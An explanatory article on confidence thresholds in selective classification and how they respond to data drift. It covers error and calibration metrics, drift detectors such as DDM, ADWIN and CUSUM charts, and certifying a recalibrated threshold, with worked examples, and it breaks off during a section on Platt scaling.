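# Automatic recalibration of confidence thresholds and retraining on hard cases after drift

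## How confidence thresholds work and what drift does to them

Many machine-learning systems do part of a job alone and leave the rest to people. A program that sorts letters or screens card payments, for example, gives each output a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the output is correct. The system acts on its own when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. Researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option. Chow formalised the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, with an explicit penalty for each rejection, as Doku (2026) recounts in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*.

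Operators set the threshold using past cases whose correct answers they know. They can count on the same error rate only while new cases resemble the old ones, and eventually customers change or a hospital buys a new scanner. Such changes over time are called drift, whether they occur in the inputs, in how often each answer is correct, or in the relation between the two. Some systems respond to drift automatically by raising an alarm, resetting the threshold, and sometimes retraining the model on recent cases that it got wrong or was unsure of. How well that works depends a good deal on what the drift has damaged.

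### Coverage and selective error

In a hypothetical example, a document classifier receives 10,000 documents a day and acts on its own whenever its confidence score is at least 0.90. It does so for 8,000 documents and sends the other 2,000 to human reviewers. Its coverage, the share of cases on which it acts on its own, is therefore 80%. It puts 160 of the 8,000 in the wrong category, so its selective error rate, the share of errors among the cases on which it acts, is 2%.

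For *n* cases with known answers, the general formula is

$$\text{selective error rate}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\neq y_i]\;\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}$$

Here $s_i$ is the confidence score of case *i*, $\tau$ is the threshold, $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer and $y_i$ is the correct one. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the top line counts the wrong answers that passed the threshold, and the bottom line counts all answers that passed it. The formula doesn't count reviewers' mistakes on the other 2,000 documents.

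Raising the threshold never increases coverage and usually lowers the error rate. In Doku's figures for a program that had to assign 10,000 hospital encounters to care pathways, the program was right 35% of the time with no threshold. At a threshold of 0.4 it acted on 23% of encounters and was right on 64% of those, and at 0.8 it acted on 3% and was right on 93%. So a classifier that is poor overall can still be accurate enough to use on a small share of cases. The accuracy above a threshold can also differ from the threshold itself. The invented classifier is 98% accurate above its threshold of 0.90 because most of the documents it accepts score well over 0.90.

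An operator can cap the error rate and act on as many cases as the cap allows, or fix the coverage (the share of cases acted on) and make as few errors as possible. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. The document classifier takes the first approach, with an error cap of 2%.

### Ranking and calibration

A threshold needs scores that rank likely successes above likely failures, but the scores don't have to be true probabilities, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They used a labelled sample to search for a threshold that would keep the error rate under a chosen limit with 99.9% probability. With a limit of 1% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, coverage was about 79% and the error rate on held-back images was 0.92%. Their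 guarantee assumes that the labelled sample and later cases come from the same distribution, which is no longer true after drift. Most earlier methods make the same assumption, according to Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*.

Calibration asks for more than order. It is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: of 100 predictions scored 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from it with the expected calibration error (ECE). The method sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

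$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin *m*. The result depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and it becomes unreliable on small test sets, a weakness that Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) stress in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. A model that is right on 90% of cases and gives every case a score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Halving all the scores of a model that ranks its answers well ruins the calibration without changing the ranking.

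### Three kinds of drift

Write *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the correct answer. Researchers sort drift by which part of their joint distribution moves.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(*X*), the mix of inputs, while P(*Y*|*X*), the chance of each answer for a given input, stays the same. If the firm in the example starts to receive more faxes, each fax still belongs in the same category as before. The model is unchanged, so each document's chance of being classified correctly is also unchanged. If every score equalled that chance, both the ranking and the probabilities would remain correct. The selective error rate could still rise if more of the accepted documents scored 0.91 and fewer scored 0.99.

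Real scores fall short of that ideal. A model may be overconfident on faxes and underconfident on typed letters, and these errors can cancel out on average until the share of faxes grows. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) notes that perfect calibration holds when the mix of inputs changes, but if miscalibration varies with the input, average calibration will generally change. The ranking of cases by score also gets worse under drift. In tests reported in the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital system outside the training data, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would have allowed as the shift grew heavier.

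**Label shift** is a change in P(*Y*), how common each answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as ever. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses the example of an outbreak: the symptoms of the disease are unchanged, but more of the people who show them now have it. The model's probabilities are then wrong in a predictable direction. Because P(*X*|*Y*) is constant, Bayes' theorem gives the correction, here in the form found in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026):

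$$p_{\text{new}}(y|x)=\frac{w_y\,p_{\text{old}}(y|x)}{\sum_k w_k\,p_{\text{old}}(k|x)},\qquad w_y=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

With two categories, the correction for label shift multiplies every case's odds by the same factor, so the order of cases by probability of (say) "complaint" does not change. In this sense, van Amsterdam finds that label shift preserves a model's ability to separate positives from negatives but not its calibration. A confidence threshold, however, applies to the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives, and the order of cases by that confidence can change. Suppose complaints rise from 20% to 50% of the mail, which multiplies the odds of "complaint" by four. A letter that the model called a complaint with probability 0.95 should now get 0.99, while one that it called something else with probability 0.96 should now get 0.86. The second letter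 used to have the higher confidence, but it is now below the threshold of 0.90.

**Concept drift** is a change in P(*Y*|*X*). If the firm moves warranty claims from the complaints department to the repairs department, a letter identical to last month's now has a different correct category. The model still scores such letters as high as before but gets them wrong, so its probabilities are miscalibrated and some of its worst errors are among its highest-ranked predictions. The inputs need not look unusual. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) classes covariate shift as visible without outcome labels, label shift as partly visible and concept drift as invisible.

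Once confidence no longer ranks predictions reliably, raising the threshold can make results worse. Doku trained a model on early film ratings, tested it on later ones, and withheld the predictions based on the least data. The typical rating error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 as the share withheld rose to 10%, then climbed to 1.035 at 25%, which is worse than withholding nothing. When Doku instead measured confidence by the disagreement among five models, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small reversal. The differences are small, they come from one dataset, and a split by date probably mixes several kinds of drift, but they are enough to show that a higher threshold doesn't always reduce error.

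### What an update can change

After a shift, the invented classifier still accepts 8,000 documents a day at a threshold of 0.90, but it now gets 560 of them wrong, a selective error rate of 7%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 brings the rate back to 2% but lowers coverage to 55%. The classifier then accepts 5,500 documents a day, with 110 errors, and people review 4,500 instead of 2,000.

The arithmetic locates the damage. The 2,500 documents that score between 0.90 and 0.97 contain 560 − 110 = 450 errors, or 18%. Calibrated scores in that band would allow 10% at most. (The overall 7% proves nothing by itself, since a calibrated model with a threshold of 0.90 could err that often.) If the average score is 0.94 in the lower band and 0.985 in the upper one, the ECE over the accepted documents is

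$$\frac{2{,}500}{8{,}000}\,|0.82-0.94|+\frac{5{,}500}{8{,}000}\,|0.98-0.985|\approx 0.04$$

That looks mild for a system with a gap of 12 percentage points just above its old threshold.

An update can change the threshold, the map from raw scores to probabilities, or the model. Recalibration covers changes to the threshold or the map, since these leave the model unchanged.

- **The threshold.** Moving it picks another point on the same curve of error against coverage. It is cheap and easy to undo, and it cannot give the classifier both 2% error and 80% coverage if the curve no longer passes through that point.
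- **The map.** A new map might turn a raw 0.93 into 0.82, so that the number means what it appears to mean. If the map keeps the order of the scores, however, every threshold on the new scale accepts the same documents as some threshold on the old one. With the threshold back at 0.90 on the corrected scale, reviewers could still face 4,500 documents. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that order-preserving maps do little for selective performance for this reason. A map that uses more than the score, such as the label-shift correction above, can reorder cases.
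- **The model.** Retraining changes its parameters, and with them both the answers and the ranking. After the warranty claims have moved departments, no threshold will make the old model send them to repairs.

Rabanser and Papernot also give a way to see how much of the lost coverage comes from poor ranking. Suppose the drifted classifier would get 8,800 of the 10,000 documents right if it answered all of them. A perfect ranking would put those 8,800 first and allow 88% coverage with no errors. The actual scores allow 55% coverage at a 2% error rate. Most of the lost coverage therefore comes from scores that no longer separate right answers from wrong ones well, and better scores could recover some of it even if the answers stayed the same. Retraining may or may not improve the scores. Because it changes them, the old threshold has no particular meaning for the retrained model, which needs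 a new one.

### From monitoring to release

The whole process runs in a loop.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Inputs, scores, reviewers' decisions, outcomes as they arrive | Summaries of recent cases beside a reference period |
| Detect | Those summaries | An alarm, or none |
| Decide | The alarm, freshly labelled recent cases, limits on labelling and computing | A choice to wait, repair the data, recalibrate or retrain |
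| Recalibrate or retrain | Recent labelled cases; for retraining, also hard cases and stored older ones | A candidate threshold, map or model |
| Test | The candidate, and labelled cases that played no part in making it | A pass or a fail |
| Release | A candidate that passed | The updated system, a saved copy of the old one, a new reference period |

Labels are scarce and can arrive late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a loan default months after lending the money. Monitoring therefore relies on inputs and scores, which statistical drift detectors compare with those from the reference period. In the document example, reviewers supply some labels quickly, but only for documents below the threshold, so these labels don't directly measure errors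 among the 8,000 above it.

The right response to a drift alarm depends on its cause. Leest and colleagues describe a music service whose records show listeners becoming less active. The listeners may really be using the service less, which may call for recalibration or retraining. Or a failed step in the data pipeline may have filled their activity counts with zeros. In that case, someone should repair the pipeline, because retraining would fit the model to faulty data.

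*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that decides how to respond to drift. It turns the monitoring signals into a probability for each type of drift, then requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound stays under a set limit, the controller may take steps that need few resources, such as recalibration. Above the limit, it abstains or hands cases to people and moves towards retraining or restoring an earlier model, with a minimum wait between such resource-intensive steps. The guarantee depends on the sample being random, so the cases already sent to reviewers can't be used instead.

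The operator tests the candidate against the current system on cases that were not used for retraining or for choosing the threshold. The operator can then release it gradually through a canary release, which gives the new version a small share of live traffic first and keeps the old one ready. From then on, the new threshold determines which documents people see, and therefore which labels are available for the next round of monitoring.

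## Detecting that performance has shifted

An operator can detect a rise in the error rate directly by checking a random sample of the cases on which the system acted. The document classifier files 8,000 documents a day on its own, and its error rate among them rises from 2% to 7%. Suppose a clerk checks 150 of those documents each day, and the firm treats seven or more errors as an alarm. At a 2% error rate, the clerk finds three errors a day on average, and the firm gets a false alarm on about 3% of days. At 7%, the clerk finds 10.5 on average, and the firm misses the rise on about 9% of days. A sample of 50 is too small, because with an alarm at three or more errors, the firm would get a false alarm on 8% of days and miss the rise on 31%.

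About 150 labelled cases a day are enough to tell a 2% error rate from a 7% one. Detecting a smaller change takes far more cases, at least 2,000 to tell 2% from 3% with similar reliability. The cases also have to come from above the threshold, where reviewers don't normally look, so the firm has to pay for an audit sample (cases drawn at random, with known probability, and labelled regardless of the system's confidence).

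### False alarms, delay and late labels

A 3% chance of a false alarm each day means about one a month. If the firm raises the alarm level from seven errors to nine, false alarms fall to about one in 300 days, but the clerk misses the real rise on 27% of days. Every detector involves this trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a false alarm as an alarm raised when the distribution has not changed, and detection delay as the number of time steps between a change and the first alarm. In the example, each day of delay adds 400 misfiled documents (560 instead of 160).

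Late labels add to the delay. If the firm had no clerk and departments took two weeks to return misfiled documents, it would misfile another 5,600 before the first evidence arrived. Recent error rates would also look too low, because some misfiled documents would not have been returned yet.

### Monitoring the error rate

Detectors for data streams update their evidence after every labelled case instead of once a day. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks the error rate $p_t$ over all labelled cases since the last reset, together with its standard deviation $\sigma_t=\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)/t}$. It also stores $p_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$, the values at the point where $p_t+\sigma_t$ was lowest. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the rule in the form that a later variant, RDDM, shares with it:

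$$\text{warning: } p_t+\sigma_t\ge p_{\min}+2\sigma_{\min}\qquad\text{drift: } p_t+\sigma_t\ge p_{\min}+3\sigma_{\min}$$

At the warning level the system starts storing recent cases, and at the drift level it retrains on them and resets the statistics. Suppose DDM has received labels for 1,000 accepted documents, with an error rate of 2%. Then $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.44 percentage points, the warning level is 2.9% and the drift level is 3.3%. If the error rate on new documents then rises to 7%, DDM should reach the warning level after about 90 more labelled documents and the drift level after about 205.

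DDM reacts slowly after a long stable period because the old cases dominate the average. After 10,000 stable documents instead of 1,000, it would need about 580 more to reach the drift level. RDDM discards older cases, and according to Khan and Sadaoui it detects more drifts than DDM and does so earlier, though it has more settings to tune.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids the single long average. It keeps a window *W* of recent results, splits it into an older and a newer part, and raises an alarm if the two error rates differ by more than

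$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}$$

where |*W*| is the number of results in the window, *m* is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ sets how readily the detector raises an alarm. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part, so the window is long in quiet periods and short after a change. (Some systems also use this alarm as their trigger for retraining.) The bound is cautious. With δ = 0.05 and two parts of equal length, a gap of five percentage points counts as drift only once each part holds more than 2,500 labelled cases. That is many more than the clerk needed, partly because the bound holds for any error rate and so gains nothing from the fact that counts of rare errors vary little.

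### Monitoring calibration

Under covariate shift, the error rate can rise while the confidence scores remain correct. To find out whether the scores themselves have gone wrong, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapt the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool for factory quality control that dates from 1954. Their chart weighs two hypotheses about each outcome: that the stated probability *p* is right, and that the true probability is

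$$g(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

Here δ (unrelated to ADWIN's) multiplies the odds, and γ makes the probabilities more extreme or less. The operator fixes both in advance, at the smallest miscalibration worth detecting quickly. After each outcome the chart adds $W_t$, the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is under *g*(*p*) than under *p*, and never lets the sum fall below zero:

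$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+W_t)$$

In the document example, the event could be "the assigned category is right", with the confidence score as its stated probability. With δ = ½ and γ = 1, a right answer on a document scored 0.94 lowers the sum by 0.06, and a wrong one raises it by 0.63. If 94% of such documents are right, the sum tends to fall back towards zero. In the drifted classifier's lower band, only 82% are right, and the sum climbs by about 0.07 per document on average.

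At each step, a program simulates thousands of sets of outcomes from the stated probabilities and sets the alarm limit so that only a small, chosen share of the simulated sums exceed it. Franck and colleagues tested the chart with that share at 0.5%, which should give one false alarm every 200 steps on average. With calibrated predictions, false alarms came every 205 to 234 steps on average. With miscalibrated predictions, the alarm came after 14 to 43 steps, depending on the type of error and the number of outcomes per step. The test conditions were favourable because each chart was set up to detect the exact miscalibration in the simulation.

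They then applied the chart to CIFAR-10 photographs, using a neural network trained to tell vehicles from animals. They left birds and aeroplanes out of both the training data and the data used to recalibrate the network's scores. The chart raised no alarm over the first 3,500 monitored images, which contained neither. From image 3,501 on, half the images showed a bird or an aeroplane, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. In a control run with a network trained on every type of image, the chart raised no alarm over 7,500 images.

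Detection after thirty-three images is very fast, but every label arrived immediately and the new types made up half the stream from the start. Franck and colleagues expect a longer delay when new types appear only occasionally. The choice of δ and γ also mattered. The team ran four charts on the drifted images, each set to detect a different direction of miscalibration, and two raised no alarm. An operator who doesn't know which direction to expect needs several charts at once, and each extra chart adds to the chance of a false alarm.

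They also advise finding out why the probabilities stopped matching the outcomes before recalibrating after an alarm. Running an error-rate detector alongside the calibration chart could help identify the cause. If the error rate has risen but the chart has raised no alarm, the likelier cause is a harder mix of cases whose predicted probabilities still match the outcomes.

### Alarms without labels

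When labels are late or too expensive, a detector can compare inputs from two periods. For a single measurement, such as document length, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For many measurements, the Discriminative Drift Detector (D3) trains a second classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones. If that classifier does this well, the inputs have changed. D3 measures the classifier's success by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen recent case above a randomly chosen old one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Khan and Sadaoui note that D3 finds only linear differences, and that tests on distributions tend to need a lot of data and produce more false alarms. For example, a new letterhead could trigger a false alarm by changing the inputs without affecting any answers.

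Tests on the confidence scores are closer to the model's behaviour. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues describe one approach in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021). They store the scores from a test set on which the model performed acceptably, then compare their distribution with that of the scores from each new window of production data, using a *t*-test or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test can cover all cases together or each predicted label separately. In one experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 without one of its ten classes, then mixed images of that class into the stream. The method detected the change once the new class made up 7% of the images. Detection meant that at least half of 50 or more simulated runs raised an alarm, so at 7% the method could still miss the change in up to half of runs.

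Ackerman and colleagues found that a model's confidence scores may go up or down on unfamiliar data, so a drop in average confidence is not a safe alarm rule by itself. Repeated testing is also a problem, because an ordinary *t*-test has its stated false-alarm rate only for a sample size fixed beforehand. An operator who tests again after every batch will eventually get an alarm by chance alone. Ackerman and colleagues therefore also use sequential change-point tests, which hold the chance of a false alarm at a fixed level at every step and do not require the operator to know the distribution before or after the change.

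The easiest option is to count how often the model predicts each label. Suppose the document classifier recognises 90% of complaints and wrongly labels 5% of other letters as complaints. If true complaints rise from 20% to 50% of the mail, predicted complaints rise from 22% to 47.5%, and a simple test on the counts will detect that within a few dozen letters. Ackerman and colleagues hold that a change in class frequencies (label shift) normally doesn't affect accuracy and isn't drift as they define it. That seems too relaxed for a system with a confidence threshold, because label shift affects the scores.

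| The detector monitors | Labels needed | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift, inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (DDM, ADWIN) | Yes | If the error rate changes | If the error rate changes | If the error rate changes among labelled cases |
| Calibration (CUSUM) | Yes | If average calibration changes | Usually | If calibration changes among labelled cases |
| Inputs (D3) | No | Usually, even if harmless | Usually | No |
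| Confidence scores | No | If the scores move | If the scores move | No |
| Predicted labels | No | If the mix of predictions moves | Usually | No |

The calibration chart suits label shift particularly well when there are two categories, because δ in the formula for *g*(*p*) then equals the factor by which the odds change.

The last column of the table follows from the fact that, for a fixed model, confidence scores and predicted labels are functions of the input. If P(*X*) has not changed, neither has the distribution of any function of *X*, so a test on it will raise an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate. When the firm moves warranty claims to the repairs department, the only change is in the correct answer, which label-free tests do not use.

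Labels help only if they come from the affected documents. If the warranty letters all score above 0.90, reviewers never handle them, and a DDM or CUSUM chart that runs on reviewers' decisions alone will raise no alarm either. A random audit of accepted documents would include them. The inputs often change at the same time as the answers, so a label-free detector may still raise an alarm, but the operator can't count on it. The experiments of Ackerman and colleagues don't show how often this happens, because they simulated drift mainly by adding inputs that were absent from the model's training. An attacker may also choose inputs that keep all these statistics steady.

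### Alarm levels that adapt

DDM's two and three standard deviations, ADWIN's δ and the clerk's seven errors are all settings that someone chooses once. Lu and colleagues argue that this choice should be guided by accuracy after the system has responded, not by prompt detection alone. In one of their examples, the correct answers follow a new rule for a single case and then return to the old one. A perfect detector would make the system retrain twice, while missing the change would cause at most one error. No single alarm level is best for every stream, because a level sensitive enough for a stream with a lasting change can be too sensitive for a similar stream with a momentary one.

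A three-step proof shows that the best alarm level that varies over time is at least as good as the best fixed one.

1. Divide the stream into segments with one drift each.
2. For each segment, choose the fixed level that gives the highest accuracy there.
3. Switch between these levels at the segment boundaries. No fixed level can do better in any segment, so none can do better in total.

The theorem's claim that an adaptive level is at least as good as a fixed one is nearly automatic, because a fixed level is an adaptive one that never moves. The adaptive level is strictly better only if no single level is best in every segment. The proof also relies on levels chosen in hindsight, using the segment boundaries and the resulting accuracies, which is information that a running system does not have. It adds up the segments as if the level used in one had no effect on the next, although a model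 carries over what it learned. So the theorem gives a reason to look for an adaptive rule but does not show that any particular rule works.

Lu and colleagues propose a rule, Dynamic Threshold Determination, that runs a trial after each alarm to decide whether to change the alarm threshold. The trial compares three versions of the model side by side on a few batches of labelled data. The first adapts to the batch before the alarm, as if the alarm had come late. The second adapts to the current batch, and the third does not adapt, as if the alarm were false. The most accurate version stays in use. If it is the first, the threshold drops to the test statistic's value for the previous batch. If it is the third, the threshold rises to just above the current value. Otherwise, the threshold stays the same. The trial takes up to three times as much computation. Because only an alarm can start a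 trial, the rule cannot lower a threshold that is too high to produce any alarms.

In their most striking result, on records of flight delays with a very simple classifier, the rule cut the alarms of a detector called HDDM-W from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from under 49% to 58.3%. With a neural network and the same detector, the rule raised accuracy from 60.6% to 64.6%. Accuracy rose in most of their comparisons across seven types of dataset, but not all. When the simple classifier was retrained only after alarms, adding the rule to a related detector, HDDM-A, lowered accuracy on the flight data from 55.6% to 52.2%. Lu and colleagues attribute such cases to a version that did well by chance during the short trial. They measured accuracy over all cases, and their system had no confidence threshold, so the effect on selective error is unknown.

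### How detectors compare

Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 methods, including ADWIN, RDDM and D3 but not the original DDM, on six artificial streams and two real ones (electricity prices and network intrusions). After each alarm, they retrained a simple classifier on recent cases and measured its AUC. The six methods that compare windows of data performed almost equally. With decision trees as the classifier, their average AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.61 on abrupt drifts and from 0.59 to 0.60 on gradual ones. Lu and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding that different tests lead to similar accuracy when their alarm levels are set to make them equally sensitive.

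Ensembles, which keep several models and reweight or replace them as data arrive, did much better. Adaptive Random Forest, which uses trees, averaged 0.94 on both abrupt and gradual drifts. On the real streams it scored only 0.73, below most of the single detectors. Another ensemble, the Accuracy Updated Ensemble, scored highest on those streams, at 0.88.

The ensembles' lead reflects how they adapt more than how they detect drift. On the artificial stream with abrupt changes in a sine-shaped boundary, a tree that retrained on ADWIN's alarms had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while Adaptive Random Forest, which uses ADWIN-style detectors inside its own trees, reached 0.98. A prompt alarm is of little use if the retrained model has too few recent cases to learn from. Khan and Sadaoui reported only the AUC, although they could also have reported detection delays and false alarms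 because the positions of the drifts in the artificial streams were known. An operator who needs those figures has to measure, on the system's own past data, how many days of errors pass before an alarm and how many alarms a year are false.

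## Resetting the threshold on recent labelled cases

After an alarm, the easiest response is to leave the model unchanged and choose a new threshold. The operator collects a window of recent labelled cases and calculates the share of accepted cases that the model got wrong at each candidate threshold. The operator then chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this share within the limit, because it gives the most coverage.

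Suppose the firm labels a random sample of 2,000 documents from the week after the shift, whatever their scores. Of these, 1,600 score at least 0.90, and the model misclassified 112 of them (7%). A threshold of 0.97 would accept 1,100 documents with 22 errors (exactly 2%), so the firm moves the threshold to 0.97.

Finding 22 errors in a sample of 1,100 documents doesn't establish a true error rate of 2%. A threshold with a true rate of 2.5% would produce 22 or fewer errors about 17% of the time. Searching for the lowest threshold that seems good enough makes such an underestimate more likely, because the search favours thresholds that produced few errors in this sample by chance.

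### Certifying the new threshold

A safer rule puts an upper bound on the true error rate. If the model accepts *m* labelled cases and gets *k* of them wrong, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of *b* that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate is *b*. With δ = 0.05, the bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of samples. Geifman and El-Yaniv based their threshold search on this equation.

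With no errors, the left side is (1 − *b*)^*m*. Since 0.95⁵⁹ and 0.98¹⁴⁹ are both just under 0.05, the operator needs 59 accepted cases without an error to certify a limit of 5%, and 149 to certify a limit of 2%. If there is one error, the 2% limit requires 236 cases. Even a threshold with a true error rate of 0.5% often fails such a small test, because a sample of 150 accepted cases is free of errors only 47% of the time.

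The bound applies to one threshold, chosen in advance. An operator who tries ten thresholds and keeps any that pass has ten chances to be wrong. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with fixed sequence testing. Before looking at the labels, the operator lists the candidates from strict to permissive. The operator then tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed.

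Testing the thresholds in order controls how often the search passes one whose true error rate is over the limit. The first such threshold in the list passes in at most 5% of samples, and the operator reaches later ones only if it passes. So the search makes this mistake in at most 5% of samples, however long the list is.

For the firm's sample, with candidates at 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90, the search ends at the third test:

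| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result at a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 1.5% | Pass |
| 0.98 | 850 | 9 | 1.1% | 1.8% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 1,100 | 22 | 2.0% | 2.8% | Fail, stop |

The firm therefore sets the threshold at 0.98. Coverage is 42.5% instead of the 55% it would be at 0.97, and people review 5,750 documents a day instead of 4,500. The 0.97 threshold would have passed only if the sample had contained 14 errors or fewer.

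The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the candidates. With ten candidates, each gets 0.5%, and neither 0.99 nor 0.98 would pass on these data. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which makes the correction smaller because it examines at most 11 thresholds in a sample of 2,000, however many distinct scores the sample contains. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same search to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

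Fixed sequence testing can stop without certifying any threshold if it starts with one so strict that it accepts too few labelled cases. A threshold that accepts only 100, for example, can't pass at a 2% limit even if there are no errors. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. Twenty-five images were enough for their error limit of 15% at 90% confidence, but would be far too few for the firm. They also describe a version that divides the 5% among several starting points.

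In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured how coverage depends on the number of labels when certifying a 5% error limit for a CIFAR-10 network with 92.9% test accuracy. With the entropy of the network's probabilities as the score, certified coverage was 71% with 250 labelled images, 81% with 500 and 85% with 1,000. The bounds were very conservative because they had to hold at once for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With 1,000 labels, the chosen threshold accepted 846 images with 15 errors, for a bound of 4.0%. Testing that threshold alone would have given a bound of 2.7%, and its error rate on the test images was 2.05%. The figures come from a single training run on clean images, so they show how the number of labels affects coverage without drift.

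### How far back to look

The easy way to get more labels is to include older cases, but after drift these may no longer reflect how the system behaves. Suppose the clerk labels 150 accepted documents a day, and the error rate is near 2% but rising by 0.1 percentage points a day. One day's sample has a standard error of 1.1 points, which is too noisy to be very useful. Pooling twenty days of samples reduces the standard error to 0.26 points, but the average then lags about 0.95 points behind today's rate. The window that best balances sampling error and lag is about seven days, and its estimate is typically off by half a point. If the error rate rises ten times more slowly, the best window is about 30 days.

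The operator rarely knows how fast the error rate is changing, so the length of any fixed window is partly a guess. After an abrupt change, the right choice is to drop all earlier cases. ADWIN does this automatically once it has enough cases to detect the change.

Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, measured how calibration changed over time in an industrial dataset. It covered 36 months of readings from gas sensors, which change as they age. They trained several common types of model on half the data from the first ten months, and all the models' confidence scores were well calibrated on the other half. On the remaining 26 months, calibration was much worse for every type, though random forests (averages of many decision trees) worsened least. The results also varied more between repeated training runs,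 so good calibration at the start was a poor guide to calibration later. The researchers didn't recalibrate the models at intervals, so their results show how much calibration can worsen when the labelled cases are old, but not how long a window of recent cases should be.

A window that spans a change can also produce a misleading certificate. If the error rate above a threshold was 0.5% in the first half of the window and 3% in the second, the sample averages 1.75%. With enough labels, the operator would certify that the error rate is below 2% when it is now 3%.

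Even a certificate from a uniform window covers only cases from the same distribution. Suppose the firm certifies a threshold of 0.98, and the following week it moves warranty claims to the repairs department. The model now misfiles a hundred letters a day that it used to file correctly, all with scores above 0.99, and the error rate above the threshold jumps from 1.1% to 3.4%. Recertifying every week shortens the time that an outdated threshold stays in use but doesn't remove the risk. It also adds a small risk, since 52 certificates with a 5% chance of failure each could produce two or three bad thresholds a year even without drift. Methods that adjust the threshold after every outcome don't assume that the distribution stays the same, but they offer a different kind of guarantee.

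### Temperature, Platt and isotonic calibration

A certified threshold uses scores only to rank cases. If people or other programs also read the scores as probabilities, the operator has to refit the map from raw scores to probabilities. The refit should use labelled cases that are not in the certification test, because the test assumes that the scores were fixed before anyone looked at its labels.

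**Temperature scaling**, which Guo and colleagues made popular, has one parameter. If $z_k$ is the network's raw output for category *k*, the new probabilities are

$$p_T(k|x)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The probabilities become less extreme when the temperature *T* is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1. The category with the largest $z_k$ still has the highest probability, so the model's answers don't change. A program chooses the *T* that minimises the average of $-\log p_T(y_i|x_i)$, which penalises giving the correct answer a low probability.

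Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a single best temperature exists as long as the window contains at least one error. Without errors, the best fit is a temperature of zero, which turns every score into 1. A short window can easily contain no errors. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 50 accepted documents has none 36% of the time, and recalibrating on such a sample would make an overconfident model more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1.

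**Platt scaling** adds a second parameter:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here *s* is a raw score, *q* is the new probability, and the program fits *a* and *b* on the labelled window. To recalibrate a confidence score *p*, the operator can use its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as *s*.

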